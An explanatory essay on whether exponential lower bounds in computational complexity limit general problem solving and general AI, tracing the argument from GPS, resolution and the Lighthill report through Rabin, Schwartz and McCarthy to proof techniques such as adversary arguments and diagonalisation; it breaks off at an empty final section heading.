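# Does the cost of general problem solving grow exponentially? Complexity lower bounds, search and general AI

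## What does the argument claim?

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that measures how much time and memory a problem needs as it gets larger. An argument that dates from the first decades of artificial intelligence research uses this theory to set a limit on general problem solving. The argument is that for many kinds of problem, the time or memory needed by even the most efficient possible procedure grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A machine that relies on one general procedure would therefore do well on textbook cases but fail on cases of realistic size, however fast its hardware became. People still make this argument. The forum post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* warns that a large family of tasks needs computing time that grows exponentially with size, and attributes this to the mathematical structure of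 the tasks rather than to poor engineering.

Several of the terms in this argument have exact meanings that differ from everyday use, and a good deal turns on them.

### Instances, algorithms and search spaces

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route for a van that leaves a depot, delivers to a list of addresses and returns. An *instance* is one particular list of places, with the distances between them. Its *size*, written n, is the number of places, including the depot. An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure that gives the right answer for every instance.

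The *search space* is the set of candidate answers, here all the orders in which the van could visit the addresses. The driver has n − 1 places to choose from first, then n − 2, and so on, which makes (n − 1)! orders. That is 362,880 orders for ten places and about 1.2 × 10^17 for twenty. A computer that checked a billion orders a second would get through all the orders for ten places in under a millisecond, but would take almost four years for twenty.

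Many tasks branch more evenly. Suppose the driver must find a way across an unfamiliar town where every junction offers three onward roads. There are 3 possible routes after one junction, 9 after two and 27 after three. With b choices at each step (the *branching factor*) and d steps to the goal (the *depth*), a blind search examines about b^d possibilities. Doubling the depth squares this number, so twenty junctions give 3.5 billion routes and forty give 1.2 × 10^19.

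The argument also applies to problems that don't involve roads, such as finding proofs. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, discusses a question the logician Kurt Gödel raised in a 1956 letter about whether a given mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer could in principle check all 2^n strings of n bits, but for n = 1000, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the computer finished.

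A problem with a large search space isn't necessarily slow to solve, because a good algorithm can skip most of the space. Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, found such an algorithm for the delivery round in 1962. If two partial rounds have visited the same places and ended at the same stop, they can be completed in the same ways, so the algorithm keeps only the shorter one. It stores one path for each combination of visited places and last stop, and takes about n²·2^n steps for n places. For twenty places that is about 420 million steps, which the same computer finishes in less than half a second. Forty places would take it 20 days, and sixty about 130,000 years.

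More than sixty years of research have hardly lowered this figure. *Optimal chain density, entropy, and space-time tradeoffs for the TSP* (Andoni, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the 1962 algorithm as the fastest exact method in the worst case. According to *Traveling Salesman Problem on Graphs with Proportional Independent Set* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 refinement reduced the factor multiplying 2^n, but nobody has reduced the base 2 for arbitrary distances.

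The *worst case* is the instance of a given size that takes the most computation to solve. A worst-case figure doesn't reflect easier instances. For example, if all the addresses lie along one straight road, the driver can go to one end, then to the other, and come back, with no search needed.

### What a faster machine buys

The computation needed to solve a problem grows *polynomially* if it is bounded by some fixed power of the problem size n, such as n² or n³. It grows *exponentially*, in the strict sense, if it behaves like c^n for a constant c above 1, so that each extra unit of size multiplies the computation by c.

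More computing power multiplies the size of the instances a machine can solve in a given time when running time is polynomial, but only adds to it when running time is exponential. For example, if running time grows as n², a machine a million times faster can handle instances a thousand times larger in the same time. If running time grows as c^n, the size increases by only k = 13.8 / ln c, the value for which c^k equals one million. This increase is the same whether the old machine could handle thirty places or three thousand.

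How much it adds depends on c. Fang and colleagues report the first four bases below for versions of the delivery round, and the last two are for comparison. The figures ignore polynomial factors.

| Cost grows as | Version of the problem | Extra size from a millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n | Any places, any distances | 20 |
| 1.957^n | Places in two groups, roads only between the groups | 21 |
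| 1.657^n | Does any round exist at all, distances ignored? | 27 |
| 1.26^n | At most three roads meet at each place | 60 |
| 1.1^n | Comparison | 145 |
| 1.01^n | Comparison | 1,388 |

All six rows are exponential, but a millionfold improvement takes a planner from forty stops to sixty in the top row, while in the bottom row it adds more stops than most delivery rounds would include. The base therefore deserves as much attention as the fact that the growth is exponential. Aaronson gives the extreme example of an algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n steps, which would be much faster in practice than one that takes n^10000, though only the second is polynomial. A millionfold speed-up would add about 1.4 billion units to the problem size the first could handle, and increase the size the second could handle by about 0.14 per cent. Such extreme cases are rare. Most polynomial algorithms have proved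 usable and most exponential ones have not, which is why researchers in the field are content with the distinction.

Complexity theorists also use "exponential" more loosely, for running times such as c^(n^d), where the exponent is some power of n. This looser sense became more important in October 2026 because of new results on a problem called 3SAT. An instance of 3SAT is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition requires at least one of three named variables to have the value stated for it, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment meets every condition. For decades researchers assumed that this takes c^n steps for some c above 1, a conjecture known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that these algorithms run in 2^O(n log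 log n / √log n) steps, which eventually falls below c^n for every fixed c above 1, though only just. It remains plausible that no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, which is an older and weaker conjecture.

The speed-up extends to some other hard problems, but apparently not to all. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers a group of problems, most of which require the solution to form one connected piece. Connectedness is a property of the whole solution, and the natural 3SAT encoding of it needs on the order of n log n variables, too many for the new algorithms to help.

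How much a faster computer helps depends on the form of the exponent as well as the base. For places on a flat map with straight-line distances, Brunner and colleagues derive a lower bound of only about 2^√n from the surviving conjecture. If the true running time matched this bound, a millionfold speed-up would let a planner handle roughly 1,600 places instead of 400 in the same time.

### P, NP and the classes above them

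Complexity theorists sort problems into classes, mostly of yes-or-no questions. The class *P* contains those that some algorithm answers in polynomial time even in the worst case. The class *NP* contains those whose "yes" answers come with short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a round of at most 100 kilometres?" is in NP, because anyone can add up the length of a proposed round. The definition does not require similar evidence for a "no", and failing to find such a round does not prove that none exists. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses the example of Sudoku, where a completed grid takes seconds to check but may take an hour to find.

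A *reduction* is a quick translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. For example, suppose a tourist wants to know whether they can visit every town on a map exactly once and return to the start using only direct roads. We can turn this into a question about delivery rounds by setting the distance between two towns to 1 if a direct road joins them and 2 if not, then asking whether a round of all n towns can have total length n. Such a round exists exactly when the tourist's trip is possible, so a fast algorithm for delivery rounds would also solve the tourist's problem quickly.

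A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, which makes it at least as hard as any of them. Finding the shortest route that visits every stop on a delivery round is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would mean that every problem in NP is also in P.

Whether any NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026 (Eurasia Review, *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*). Most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ. In November, Aaronson (2026) put the probability at 96 per cent in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. He had lowered his estimate from 97 to 95 when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it by a point when AI systems proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough for the argument. It would rule out polynomial algorithms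 for NP-hard problems, but ruling out growth rates between polynomial and exponential, such as n^(log n), takes a stronger assumption.

The larger classes *PSPACE* and *EXPTIME* both contain NP. *PSPACE* consists of the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Many planning problems fall in this class, because the shortest plan can itself be exponentially long. *EXPTIME* consists of the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved, without relying on any conjecture, that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the hardest of these, such as deciding who wins from a given position in chess extended to an n-by-n board.

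### The argument, step by step

With these terms, the argument has three premises and two conclusions.

1. For many classes of problem, the minimal algorithmic cost, meaning the number of steps that the cheapest algorithm correct on every instance of size n requires, grows exponentially with n.
2. A general mechanism, one procedure meant to solve problems from many domains without redesign, must face those classes.
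3. Realistic problems are large and belong to those classes.
4. So general mechanisms degrade as problems move from toy size to realistic size.
5. So general AI is limited in what it can achieve.

Premise 1 is a mathematical claim that also covers algorithms nobody has invented yet. This gives the argument its force, because if the premise holds for a class of problems, even a cleverer algorithm would not avoid the exponential growth.

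Premise 2 is about what generality requires. A program written only for delivery vans can have facts about roads and vans built into it, but a general mechanism has to work from a description of whatever task it is given, whether that task involves vans, a proof or a factory timetable.

Premise 3 is a claim about the world, and the examples people offer for it are familiar. In *Gardens of Forking Paths*, an introduction to a foundational paper on hard problems, Moore's examples include arranging a supply chain so that a product is ready by a certain date, designing a power grid, and deciding which groups to vaccinate first in an epidemic. Moore considers these problems hard partly because there are so many possible strategies, and partly because planners are unsure about the world and may not even agree on what they want.

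Conclusion 4 depends on the arithmetic of exponential growth. If a problem with n places takes at least 2^n steps, a mechanism that can handle thirty places could handle about fifty on a machine a million times faster, but it still could not handle a firm with five hundred.

Getting from there to conclusion 5 takes several more steps, which usually go unstated. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lays them out before rejecting the argument. If the computation required rises equally steeply for everyone, the best agent will solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, and these have small consequences in the long run, even when added up across many such agents.

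The essay is aimed mainly at a version of the argument by the writer Ramez Naam, who applies it to AI systems that design their successors. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work. An AI of intelligence 2, twice that of the team that built it, can then design only a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is 70 per cent of its own. The calculation does not require exponential growth, though Naam thinks such growth quite possible here and cites the travelling salesman problem as a precedent.

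### Three different limits

The word "limit" in this debate covers three claims that need different evidence.

A complexity lower bound limits every algorithm for a problem, and only a proof can establish it, though the proof may rest on a stated conjecture. In a passage that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, Aaronson observes that P ≠ NP would restrict all classical digital computation and might plausibly also apply to human brains. It would not stop robots from beating people, because the robots would need only better rules of thumb than people use, even if imperfect.

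A limit on one method is much weaker than a limit on the problem itself. On the same computer, trying every order of a twenty-place round takes years, while the 1962 algorithm takes under a second. That algorithm needs about 2^n units of memory, however, and if a planner has only a polynomial amount, the fastest method that Andoni and colleagues know of takes about 4^n steps. The difference between methods is starker for factoring whole numbers. Aaronson estimates that trying all divisors of an n-digit number takes about 2^n steps and the best known method about 2^(n^(1/3)), and nobody has proved that a far better one is impossible. If a program becomes too slow on larger instances, that is evidence about the problem, and not just about the program, only if someone can show that every other program would fail too.

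Another limit is on useful performance, meaning what a machine can achieve for somebody on the instances that actually arise, with the time available and the accuracy required. A tour of 24,978 places in Sweden, which Eurasia Review recounts, shows how much this can differ from worst-case computing time. On 18 March 2003 the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528, so any remaining improvement would be less than a hundredth of one per cent. Proving that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest took until May 2004, fourteen months after he found it, and used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) similarly distinguishes P versus NP as a formal conjecture from what people can compute in practice, where AI and other advances already deliver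 most of what P = NP would have promised.

Conversely, a better growth rate can bring no useful speed. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a 3SAT instance must be before the new method overtakes the best older ones. For algorithms built on the same plan as Anthropic's, the paper puts the threshold for general 3SAT at no less than about 2^6000 variables, whichever constants a programmer improves. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 2^266.

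## Who made this argument, and what had they seen fail?

Researchers developed the argument between the 1960s and the 1980s, after watching general programs solve small problems and then stall on larger ones. The two designs that influenced them most were the General Problem Solver, which worked backwards from a goal, and resolution, which proved theorems with a single rule of inference.

### The General Problem Solver

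Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957. Their previous program, the Logic Theorist, could only prove theorems in logic. In GPS they separated the problem-solving method from the facts about any one subject, so a user could describe a new task without rewriting the program. The description listed the *operators* that turn one situation into another and the kinds of *difference* there can be between a situation and the goal. A table showed which operators reduce which differences.

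GPS compared the present situation with the goal, picked the most important difference and looked up an operator that reduces it. If something prevented it from using that operator, it made removing the obstacle a new goal and repeated the process. Newell and Simon called this *means-ends analysis*, and illustrated it with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car's battery is flat. A garage could supply a new one, but the parent has to call the garage first, so the immediate goal becomes finding a telephone.

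By 1969, Newell and George Ernst had run GPS on eleven kinds of task, including river-crossing puzzles, simple integrals and sentence parsing. That was a wide range for one program, but the cases were small, and a person had to choose the differences for each task and rank them by importance.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how much the ranking contributed. The player must move a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom, from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing any disc on a smaller one. If the programmer ranks the position of the largest disc as the most important difference, followed by that of the second largest, and so on, means-ends analysis never makes a wrong move. If the programmer ranks the smallest disc first, the program keeps putting small discs in place and then having to move them away.

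GPS still had to search where nobody knew a perfect ranking. Its logic problems came with twelve rules for rewriting a formula, so a blind search for a ten-step derivation would examine about 12^10, or 62 billion, sequences of rules. If the table of differences cut the choice to two rules at each step, only 2^10, or 1,024, sequences would remain, but a forty-step derivation would have about 1.1 trillion. Means-ends analysis reduced the branching factor, but the number of possible sequences still grew exponentially with the length of the solution.

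### Resolution

Theorem proving looked more promising because a computer was guaranteed to find a proof if one existed. First-order logic is a formal language for statements about all the objects of some kind, or about at least one of them. Kurt Gödel showed in 1929 that every statement in this language that follows from a set of axioms has a proof, so a computer that lists all possible proofs in order will eventually find that proof. In 1965 the logician John Alan Robinson published resolution, a much better way to search for proofs.

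To prove a statement, a resolution program assumes that it is false and looks for a contradiction. The program first rewrites the axioms and this assumption as *clauses*, which are lists of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. From "A or B" and "not A or C" it derives "B or C", since A can't be both true and false. If the clauses contain variables, the program looks for values that make them match, which is called *unification*. For example, "x is not a van, or x needs a driver" and "unit 7 is a van" match if x is unit 7, and give "unit 7 needs a driver". The proof is complete when the program derives a clause with no alternatives left, which is a contradiction. Robinson proved that no other rule of inference is necessary.

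The guarantee puts no limit on how long this takes. Twenty clauses form 190 pairs. If each pair produced one new clause, the program would have 210 clauses after one round, about 22,000 after two and 241 million after three. Most pairs don't match, but if one in ten did, the total would still pass five million after five rounds. Nearly all of these clauses would have nothing to do with the theorem.

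Resolution programs with rules for skipping unpromising pairs proved elementary theorems in subjects such as group theory, but they handled everyday knowledge much less well. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, the Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie (1973) gave an example set in what was probably the simplest world anyone had seriously discussed. It contains a blind robot hand, some objects and two places, "here" and "there". The hand can go to either place, let go of what it holds or, if it is empty, pick up an object at random. Everything "here" is red, and the goal is to have a red object "there". The solution has four steps: let go, go here, pick up, go there.

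To derive this plan by logic, a program needs statements of what each action changes and what it leaves alone. Researchers call the second kind *frame axioms*. One example is that letting go of one object doesn't move the others. Ten actions and fifty properties could require as many as 500 frame axioms, and each one gives the program more clauses to combine. Michie reported that frame axioms made automatic deduction intractable even for the robot hand.

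Yet the hand has only four possible commands, counting the two destinations separately, so there are 4^4 = 256 four-step plans, and a program could simulate them all almost instantly. The explosion came from how the programmers had stated the problem. Michie did not think simulation would work in general, because simple descriptions of a situation stop working when the world becomes more complicated.

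Other groups were also moving away from uniform deduction. In the *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, addressed to the US Defense Department's research agency, researchers hoped a new programming language called PLANNER would help give programs "more capacity on real (instead of toy) problems". PLANNER let programmers state a fact together with advice about when to use it.

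### Lighthill's diagnosis and Michie's answer

Britain's Science Research Council had to decide how much AI research to fund, so it asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view. After two months of reading and talking to researchers, Lighthill (1972), in his report *Artificial Intelligence*, described widespread disappointment with the field's first twenty-five years. The council published it in 1973.

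He singled out one general cause, a "failure to recognise the implications of the 'combinatorial explosion'". By "combinatorial explosion" he meant the explosive growth in the number of ways to group the items in a knowledge base as the base gets larger. He considered this an obstacle to any system that has to organise a large body of knowledge for itself.

In theorem proving, Lighthill wrote, the combinatorial explosion rapidly cancelled out any advantage from more powerful computers and limited the practical use of resolution. It also restricted programs that learned to recognise spoken words to vocabularies about as small as the ten digits. He thought "general" problem-solving programs might interest psychologists, but they had always performed disappointingly on actual problems. The programs that did succeed used a great deal of human knowledge about a narrow subject, supplied by their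 programmers. A program that could solve problems over a wide field seemed to him "as remote as ever".

Lighthill's argument is weaker than the one later writers made. He counted groupings, which measures the size of a search space, not how much computation the best algorithm needs. He compared existing programs with what their developers had promised, and offered no proof that better ones were impossible. His remarks on resolution show why this matters. He described it as finding the most general instance that two statements have in common, but that is only the unification step. Within a few years researchers had algorithms that unify two expressions in time proportional to their length. Resolution takes a lot of computation because a prover has to repeat this step many times.

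Some of the other failures he cited had causes other than search. He thought machine translation had little future because programs handled language well only when they had very detailed knowledge of the subject under discussion. A faster search would not make up for a lack of that knowledge.

Michie, writing in *Nature* in February 1973, agreed that the combinatorial explosion was a danger. He called it the "natural enemy" of the AI researcher, and said that almost the whole craft consisted of ways to combat it. But he thought researchers could already combat it effectively with stored knowledge, which can make most of a search unnecessary. For example, in programs that interpret line drawings of solid objects, one type of junction between lines had about 125,000 conceivable labellings, but only about 70 were physically possible.

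Michie's best figures came from DENDRAL, a program by Edward Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg that works out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments it breaks into. Michie reported how many candidate structures remained after DENDRAL applied its knowledge of chemistry, first using the mass spectrum alone and then adding a count of certain carbon groups from magnetic resonance data. The compounds below all contain sulphur, and each has two more carbon atoms than the one above it.

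| Compound | Possible structures | Left with the mass spectrum | Left with both measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di-n-pentyl thioether | 989 | 12 | 1 |
| Di-n-hexyl thioether | 6,045 | 36 | 1 |
| Di-n-heptyl thioether | 38,322 | 153 | 1 |

The number of possible structures rises about sixfold from each row to the next. The number left after using the mass spectrum rises threefold and then about fourfold. Chemical knowledge therefore eliminated most candidates and slowed the growth, but did not stop it. The extra measurement left a single answer in these three cases, but not in every case. For one ether, DENDRAL reduced 151,375 possibilities to 780 and then to 21.

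Michie's most favourable example was a puzzle by John McCarthy, then at Stanford. The task is to decide whether 31 dominoes can exactly cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. A program that tries arrangements of dominoes faces a huge search, which grows with the board. But every domino covers one black square and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so the answer is no. The same reasoning works for a board of 80 by 80, or any other even size. Michie conceded that nobody had yet written a program that could find such a helpful way of looking at a problem for itself.

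Lighthill and Michie both admired DENDRAL, but they drew different conclusions from programs that depended on human experience. Lighthill saw this dependence as a serious setback for the bolder versions of AI. He wrote that in chess programs, people contributed the intelligence and the computer contributed speed and reliability. Michie accepted that a formula for judging chess positions brings in human knowledge "through the back door", but he saw nothing wrong with that, since people also acquire much of their understanding in the same way. He also pointed to Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to play far better than Samuel did.

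### Rabin's theoretical impediments

Neither man had shown that the explosion was unavoidable. The computer scientist Michael Rabin came closer in *Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence* (1974), a five-page paper for a congress in Stockholm. He concluded that the poor performance of general theorem provers might be inherent in the task. He had good reason to suspect this, because he and Michael Fischer had just proved that every algorithm for deciding whether statements about the addition of whole numbers are true takes more than exponential time in the worst case.

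A program that must settle every statement in the language correctly cannot avoid this result through a better rule of inference, order of trying clauses or choice of axioms. The language is also very weak, with no general way to express multiplication, so it cannot even define the prime numbers. With multiplication added, no algorithm can settle every statement.

Rabin's "might" is still necessary, because the theorem guarantees that some statements take an extreme amount of computation to decide, but not that these are the ones mathematicians want to prove. The theorem also doesn't explain every slow program that people had seen. Resolution failed on the robot hand even though there were only 256 plans to try, so no lower bound could be responsible. The philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo have since revived Rabin's argument for present-day AI mathematics.

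### Schwartz's limits and McCarthy's reply

In 1986 Jacob T. Schwartz, a mathematician at New York University, extended the pessimism to AI as a whole in a technical report, *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence*. The account of his argument here comes from an opponent, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy sent Schwartz a letter about the report and set out his objections in *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (1987).

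According to McCarthy, Schwartz presumed that the combinatorial explosion was the main thing limiting AI programs. Schwartz also seemed to favour extracting sharply defined problems from AI's confused goals and finding exact algorithms for them. His example was steering a robot around obstacles, for which he and Micha Sharir had published an exact algorithm in 1983. Its running time is polynomial in the complexity of the obstacles, but doubly exponential in the number of independent ways the robot can move. If one general mechanism is bound to need too much computation, a collection of specialised algorithms is the obvious alternative.

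In his essay for *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Schwartz discussed the connectionists, who wanted to model thought on networks of neurons. He did not repeat the argument about exponential cost. The connectionists doubted that people think by searching, because the brain makes sense of what it sees in little more than ten times the reaction time of a single neuron. That is too short for the senses to rely on extensive serial search, which casts doubt on the assumption that higher thought does. Schwartz doubted that these ideas would soon lead to better computers, because researchers knew so little about the brain, and he looked to experimental neuroscience for progress.

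If a search takes 2^n steps, a hundred billion neurons working in parallel would raise the largest manageable n by only about 37. A faster machine would also add only a fixed amount. If people quickly solve problems that seem to need an exponential search, either those problems must be easier than the worst case or people must be settling for imperfect answers.

In the same issue of Daedalus, Seymour Papert objected to universal mechanisms for a reason unrelated to how much computation they require. He wrote that a mechanism common to all thought might explain very little about any particular kind of thought, just as finding out how life began would not explain how tigers got their stripes.

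McCarthy rejected both parts of Schwartz's position. He used chess to argue against the remedy. The program Hitech had recently won the Pennsylvania championship against human players. It relied heavily on brute force, but also on chess lore from masters' books and from programmers. One of the programmers' discoveries was the killer heuristic, which keeps a list of moves that have worked in parallel positions and tries them first. This improves alpha-beta search, a way of skipping moves that cannot affect the decision. McCarthy said that although excellent mathematicians had worked on chess programs, none of the advances were conventional mathematical discoveries. He thought that too few of the mechanisms needed for intelligence correspond to mathematical problems that anyone can solve.

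McCarthy's deeper objection was to the diagnosis. He told Schwartz that the main difficulty in AI was "epistemology not heuristics", using terms from a paper he had written with Patrick Hayes. The *epistemological* part of a problem is to represent the world so that the solution follows from the facts, and the *heuristic* part is to find that solution. McCarthy thought programs were failing mainly because their vocabulary of functions and predicates was too narrow to express common sense or specialist knowledge, rather than because combinatorial difficulties made them slow.

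Both men discussed MYCIN, a program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections. In a 1983 paper, McCarthy wrote that MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline for a patient with cholera. This would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of the disease well before the two weeks were over. MYCIN had no way to reason about how an illness develops over time, so running it on a computer a million times faster would not have changed its advice.

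McCarthy held this position before he answered Schwartz. In a 1975 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he blamed the field's slow progress mainly on wrong or inadequate ideas about method. He wanted researchers to concentrate first on epistemological problems, and admitted that he had not persuaded many of them. He still expected machines to be able eventually to do every intellectual task that people can. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast episode on McCarthy's 1971 Turing Award lecture, Normand reads out McCarthy's remark that even in 1958 AI programs obviously lacked generality. If he was right, experience with those programs could not show how much computation generality requires, because none of them had achieved it.

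None of this conflicts with the mathematics. A lower bound such as Rabin and Fischer's is the minimum number of steps an algorithm needs once somebody has expressed the problem in a formal language. McCarthy was concerned with how to express it. We can distinguish the two kinds of failure by imagining the same program on an infinitely fast computer. The theorem prover would then find the robot hand's four-step plan, so its difficulty was speed. MYCIN's cholera patient would still die, because the program's difficulty was in how the problem had been expressed.

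McCarthy's own chess example shows that his diagnosis does not fit every program. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, so a chess program can represent all it needs to determine which moves are legal and who has won. It is limited by how many positions it can examine and how well it can judge them, which is the kind of difficulty Schwartz had in mind.

McCarthy wanted programs to hold far more knowledge in logical form, but adding knowledge can lengthen a search as well as shorten it. Using the colours of the chessboard squares replaces an enormous search with a two-line proof, whereas the frame axioms made even the robot hand's problem intractable. Lighthill had defined the combinatorial explosion as a consequence of enlarging the knowledge base. A successor to MYCIN with enough knowledge to save the cholera patient could therefore still be too slow.

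## How can one prove that every possible method is slow?

A lower bound has to cover every possible algorithm, including very strange ones. *Respect the P v NP Problem* gives an example for the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a network contains k points that are all joined to one another. The algorithm computes the network's eigenvalues, a list of numbers that describe its pattern of connections, and answers "yes" if two eigenvalues at prime-numbered positions in the list differ by more than 1/k. This algorithm doesn't work, but a proof that P ≠ NP would have to rule it out, along with infinitely many others. Researchers can't examine them one at a time, so they need arguments that cover all of them at once.

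### Search without clues

Suppose a lock has n switches, each up or down, and opens at exactly one of the N = 2^n settings. Trying a wrong setting rules out only that setting.

An *adversary argument* shows how many settings a program may have to try. In this argument, an opponent controls the lock and hasn't yet decided which setting opens it. Each time the program tries a setting, the opponent replies that the lock stays shut. These replies remain consistent until only one setting is left, so the program can't be certain of the answer before it has tried N − 1 of the N settings, however it chooses the next one to try.

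If someone sets the lock at random instead, the right setting is equally likely to come at any point in the program's order. The average number of tries is (1 + 2 + … + N)/N, which equals (N + 1)/2. For twenty switches that is about 524,000. For sixty it is about 5.8 × 10^17, which would take about eighteen years at a billion tries a second.

A quantum computer can do better. It can try all the settings at once in a *superposition*, where each setting has a weight called its *amplitude*. A measurement shows only one setting, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude. If all N settings have the same amplitude, 1/√N, the right one turns up with probability 1/N, which is no better than guessing.

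In 1996 Lov Grover found a way to increase the amplitude of the right setting. One try reverses the sign of that amplitude, and a second operation, which requires no knowledge of the lock, then makes it positive again and about three times as large as it was at the start. Each repetition adds roughly 2/√N to the amplitude. While k is small, the probability of success after k tries is about 4k²/N, compared with k/N for an ordinary computer. About √N tries are enough to find the setting.

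Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, proved that no quantum algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their reasoning resembles the adversary argument. If an algorithm makes k tries on a lock that never opens, the squared amplitudes with which it tests the N settings add up to at most k, so at least one setting receives no more than k/N. Because the algorithm gave that setting so little weight, making it open the lock changes the final state by at most about k/√N. Unless k is comparable with √N, no measurement can reliably distinguish this lock from the one that never opens.

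When N = 2^n, √N is 2^(n/2), which still grows exponentially. At a billion tries a second, a quantum computer would open the sixty-switch lock in about a second but need decades for 120 switches. Quantum search doubles the number of switches a machine can handle, whereas speeding up an ordinary machine only adds to that number.

These bounds apply only to programs that can do nothing except try settings. 3SAT also has 2^n candidate answers, but a program can read the conditions. Each condition rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so a program that works through the conditions has at most seven choices for every three variables. This gives at most 7^(n/3) combinations, or about 1.91^n. Algorithms known in October 2026 make even better use of the conditions. Bennett and colleagues showed that a fast quantum algorithm for an NP-hard problem would have to use the details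 of the problem, because trying candidates in superposition is not enough. They emphasised that they had not ruled out such an algorithm.

### Programs that examine programs

The first problems proved hard even for programs that can read everything about them were questions about programs. A program is text, so another program can take it as input. Alan Turing used this in the 1930s to prove that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

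Adding a time limit turns Turing's question into one that a computer can answer, but only slowly. The question becomes whether a program P, whose text is n symbols long, answers "yes" within 2^n steps when given its own text as input. A computer can find out by running P for 2^n steps, which takes the computer slightly more than 2^n steps.

Suppose a much faster program, Q, always answers this question correctly in about 2^(n/2) steps. We can then write a program D that runs Q on its input text and gives the opposite answer. D takes only a little longer than Q. We now run D on its own text.

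- If Q answers "yes", meaning that D will answer "yes" in time, then D answers "no".
- If Q answers "no", then D answers "yes", and does so well within 2^n steps.

Q is wrong about D in both cases, so no such program exists. This method is called *diagonalisation*. We can also make D as long as we like by adding unused lines, so Q fails at infinitely many sizes.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the general result, the *time hierarchy theorem*, in 1965. It shows that computers can always solve more problems when given a sufficiently larger time limit, so EXPTIME contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

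Cook (1983), in *An Overview of Computational Complexity*, observed that all the important lower bounds on time and memory then known rested on diagonal arguments. He considered it a weakness that the functions in the hierarchy theorems seemed contrived. Nobody wanted to compute them except to prove that they were hard. One example is finding the first digit that a given machine has produced after a given number of steps.

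### From contrived questions to chess

Reductions can transfer this hardness to more natural problems. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Since some problem in EXPTIME needs exponential time, a fast algorithm for an EXPTIME-complete problem would contradict the hierarchy theorem.

The reduction must not make instances much longer. If it turns an instance of size n into one of size n², a lower bound of 2^n for the original problem becomes only 2^√n for the new one. That still rules out every polynomial-time algorithm, but it is exponential only in the looser sense.

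Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer proved the first result of this kind in 1972. They studied patterns that describe strings of letters, in a notation where a small "2" means that the preceding pattern occurs twice. Nesting this symbol twenty times describes a string of about a million letters in a few dozen symbols. They proved that deciding whether two such patterns match the same strings requires exponential memory, and therefore exponential time. The problem is hard because a short pattern can describe an exponentially long string.

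A position in chess can do the same, because it stands for all the ways the game could continue. To see how a game can imitate a long computation, picture the computation as a table with one row for each step and one column for each memory cell. Each entry depends only on three neighbouring entries in the row above. The table is exponentially large, but two players can argue about it without writing it out:

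1. Alice claims that the last row contains the answer "yes", and names three entries in the row above that would produce it.
2. Bob chooses one of the three to dispute.
3. Alice names three entries that would produce the disputed one, and they continue up the table.
4. When they reach the top row, they compare Alice's claim with the input.

If the answer is "yes", Alice can win by telling the truth. If it isn't, at least one of her three claims must be false each time, and Bob can win by disputing a false one. Deciding who can force a win is therefore equivalent to deciding what the program answers. The players need to record only the current row and column and a few entries, although the game may last exponentially many moves.

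In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed how to translate such a game into another game about logical formulas, and then into a chess position on a large enough board. Deciding who wins from a given position on an n-by-n board is therefore EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time.

The proof depends on rules that allow games to last exponentially long. If a version of the fifty-move rule limits games to a polynomial number of moves, a polynomial amount of memory is enough to decide the winner, and the proof no longer works. The theorem is about perfect play on boards of every size, so it does not apply to playing well on the usual 8-by-8 board, which has a fixed, though enormous, number of positions.

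### Fischer and Rabin's theorem

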